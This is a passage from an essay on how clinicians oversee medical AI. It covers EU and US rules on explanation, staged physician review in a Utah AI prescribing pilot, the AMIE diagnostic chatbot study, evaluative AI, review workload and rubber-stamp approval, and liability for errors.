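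The right to an explanation is in a later chapter that the postponement does not cover, so it formally took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether a patient could use the right before then.

Its scope is also odd. The Copenhagen system evaluates emergency calls, so a caller or patient could presumably ask afterwards what part it had played. A patient whose cancer diagnosis depended on an Annex I device would have no such right under Article 86, although that patient would have more time to use an explanation. (Data-protection law gives people separate rights when a decision is fully automated.)

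### What the rules do not require

Neither the US nor the European rules require medical AI to be explainable, although people often say that the law now does. In the United States, independent review is a condition of one exemption. Developers of opaque models or software for urgent decisions can still ask the FDA to assess their products as devices. In Europe, the developer must make the output interpretable to the hospital, but could do so with clear instructions, reliable test results and an honest account of the model's limits. Article 13 doesn't mention SHAP scores, abductive explanations or any other explanation method.

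The European Commission's expert group on AI took a similar view before the Act existed. Amann and colleagues report that the group considered explanations useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI, as long as developers made unexplained systems transparent in other ways, such as by documenting the data.

A hospital could answer a patient's request for an explanation under Article 86 without describing how the model calculated its output. It could say that a program rated the call as low priority, that a dispatcher accepted the rating, and that the main reason was the caller's description of the breathing. This is close to a clinician's narrower duty to give reasons for a decision.

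The American exemption means only that the FDA does not regulate the software as a device. It is not a mark of quality, though some people treat it as one, so a hospital that buys exempt software should do more checking of its own.

### Checking prescriptions and chatbots afterwards

Review can become lighter as a system builds up a record. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes new acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician's role changes in three stages:

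| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The physician can prevent harm in the first stage. After that, the physician can only limit the harm to one patient and prevent it for later ones. Waiting until a later stage is reasonable for acne creams, since a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream, but it would be indefensible for drugs that hinder clotting in a man whose aorta may have torn.

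The number of patients also limits what the physician can learn. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients is therefore good evidence only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. Seeing none in 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6%. Both limits depend on the physician noticing every mistake and on later patients resembling the earlier ones.

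Checking a weekly sample finds mistakes even more slowly. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200 and prescribes for 200 patients a week, of whom the physician checks 20. The chance that a week's sample contains a mistake is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, so the physician would find the first one after ten or eleven weeks on average. By then, about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. The physician could find problems sooner by choosing some cases deliberately, such as patients who complained, those with unusual skin conditions, and the first patients after a software change.

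A diagnostic chatbot needs a different arrangement because a wrong diagnosis can cause immediate harm. Vedadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that could question patients but not give them individual medical advice. AMIE wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care doctor later reviewed before deciding what to tell the patient.

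In 60 simulated consultations, the researchers compared the chatbot with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who worked under the same restriction. Assessors rated the chatbot's questioning, summaries and proposals more highly, and the final decisions after a doctor's review were better. Doctors spent less time reviewing the chatbot's work than a full consultation had taken in earlier research.

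The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, as the researchers acknowledge, because clinicians can normally give advice when they take a history. Better final decisions also don't prove that the reviewers caught more mistakes, since the chatbot may have given them better drafts. A doctor who sees only the summary depends on the chatbot to have asked the right questions. If it had never asked the man on the stairs about his family, the summary wouldn't show the omission, and the doctor would need time to read the full conversation to find it.

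### Judging first, and weighing several diagnoses

Designers can choose when a clinician sees the model's answer, for example by having the clinician record a diagnosis first. The Norwegian clinicians worked this way. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's reasons first deferred to it more often. With the first diagnosis on record, a hospital can also compare it with the model's answer and the final decision to find out whether its clinicians are correcting the model or copying it.

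Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's advice has two drawbacks. It takes time, so a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't use it. Clinicians may also defend their diagnosis against better advice, and the sonographers who estimated fetal age ignored better advice more often than they followed worse advice. The method suits decisions that clinicians make at least roughly as well as the model.

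A more radical proposal is to stop giving recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that a recommendation with an explanation leaves people only to accept or reject it, and that they often don't engage with the explanation enough to do this well. Under Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the person considers possible answers and the program supplies evidence for and against each. For the man on the stairs, the screen might look like this:

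| Finding | Heart attack | Aortic dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden severe chest pain | For | For |
| New heart murmur | Little weight | For |
| Family history of weak connective tissue | Little weight | For |
| Raised troponin, if a test finds it | For | Does not rule it out |

This is close to a differential diagnosis, and it would immediately show the doctor that the murmur matters. It is also closer to Peirce's abduction than to formal abduction.

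The display can still fail if nobody thinks of the right disease, so the program should be able to add candidate diseases. It must also be able to take in the decisive findings, which FAST-NSTEMI cannot do. A language model could take them in, but it might write a persuasive case for any disease on the list.

The most serious objection is that clinicians in experiments gained most of their extra accuracy from the prediction itself. Withholding it might make them think harder but still leave them less accurate, particularly where the model is much better than they are. The favourable evidence is too limited to settle the question, so a trial should compare evaluative AI with a plain recommendation as well as with no AI.

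### Time, empty approval and liability

Review takes clinicians' time. If a department receives 200 predictions a day and someone spends 30 seconds on each, review takes 100 minutes a day. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found reports that frequent false alarms and poorly integrated displays added to the burden. In all 11 studies of paperwork, such as medical coding and note-taking, a person had to check the AI's draft and sign it off, but only three measured efficiency objectively. A hospital that counts the time a model saves without subtracting the time spent checking its output will overestimate the benefit.

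When nearly every output is right, reviewers may naturally save time by approving outputs without really looking at them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a program that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations most when a case was complex or the tool was new, and expected to need them less as they became familiar with it. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, most were not very concerned, provided the alert was accurate.

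That attitude is efficient as long as the alerts stay accurate. But the researchers showed clinicians only correct alerts, and at the bedside a clinician does not know whether an alert is correct. If clinicians stop reading explanations once they trust a tool, nobody may be reading them when the tool begins to fail on a new group of patients.

A hospital can use simple arithmetic to detect whether reviewers are approving predictions without properly checking them. Suppose later tests show that a model was wrong about 5% of patients, and that reviewers overruled it for 0.5%. Even if they were right each time, they caught only a tenth of the errors. The hospital could also add test cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and count how many of the mistakes they find. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends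 measuring how well people detect errors, when they accept or reject advice, and their time and workload.

Approval without real review is also unfair to reviewers, who are easy to blame because they signed. Courts generally judge a clinician by what a competent colleague would have done, so a doctor could be at fault for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Developers of software that is exempt in the United States can argue in their defence that the exemption is based on the assumption that professionals will rely mainly on their own judgement. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely study it, so there is little evidence about how hospitals divide responsibility in practice.

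European law is moving some of the risk to developers. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The doctor and the hospital can still be liable under national law.

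A fair division of blame would depend on what the reviewer could see, how long they had and what they could change. A doctor who has ten minutes and is told clearly that the model does not use murmurs should answer for ignoring one. If the hospital gives the same doctor only five seconds and a percentage, more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital. Signing off should not make a doctor responsible for an error that no explanation could have revealed, such as a laboratory swapping blood samples.
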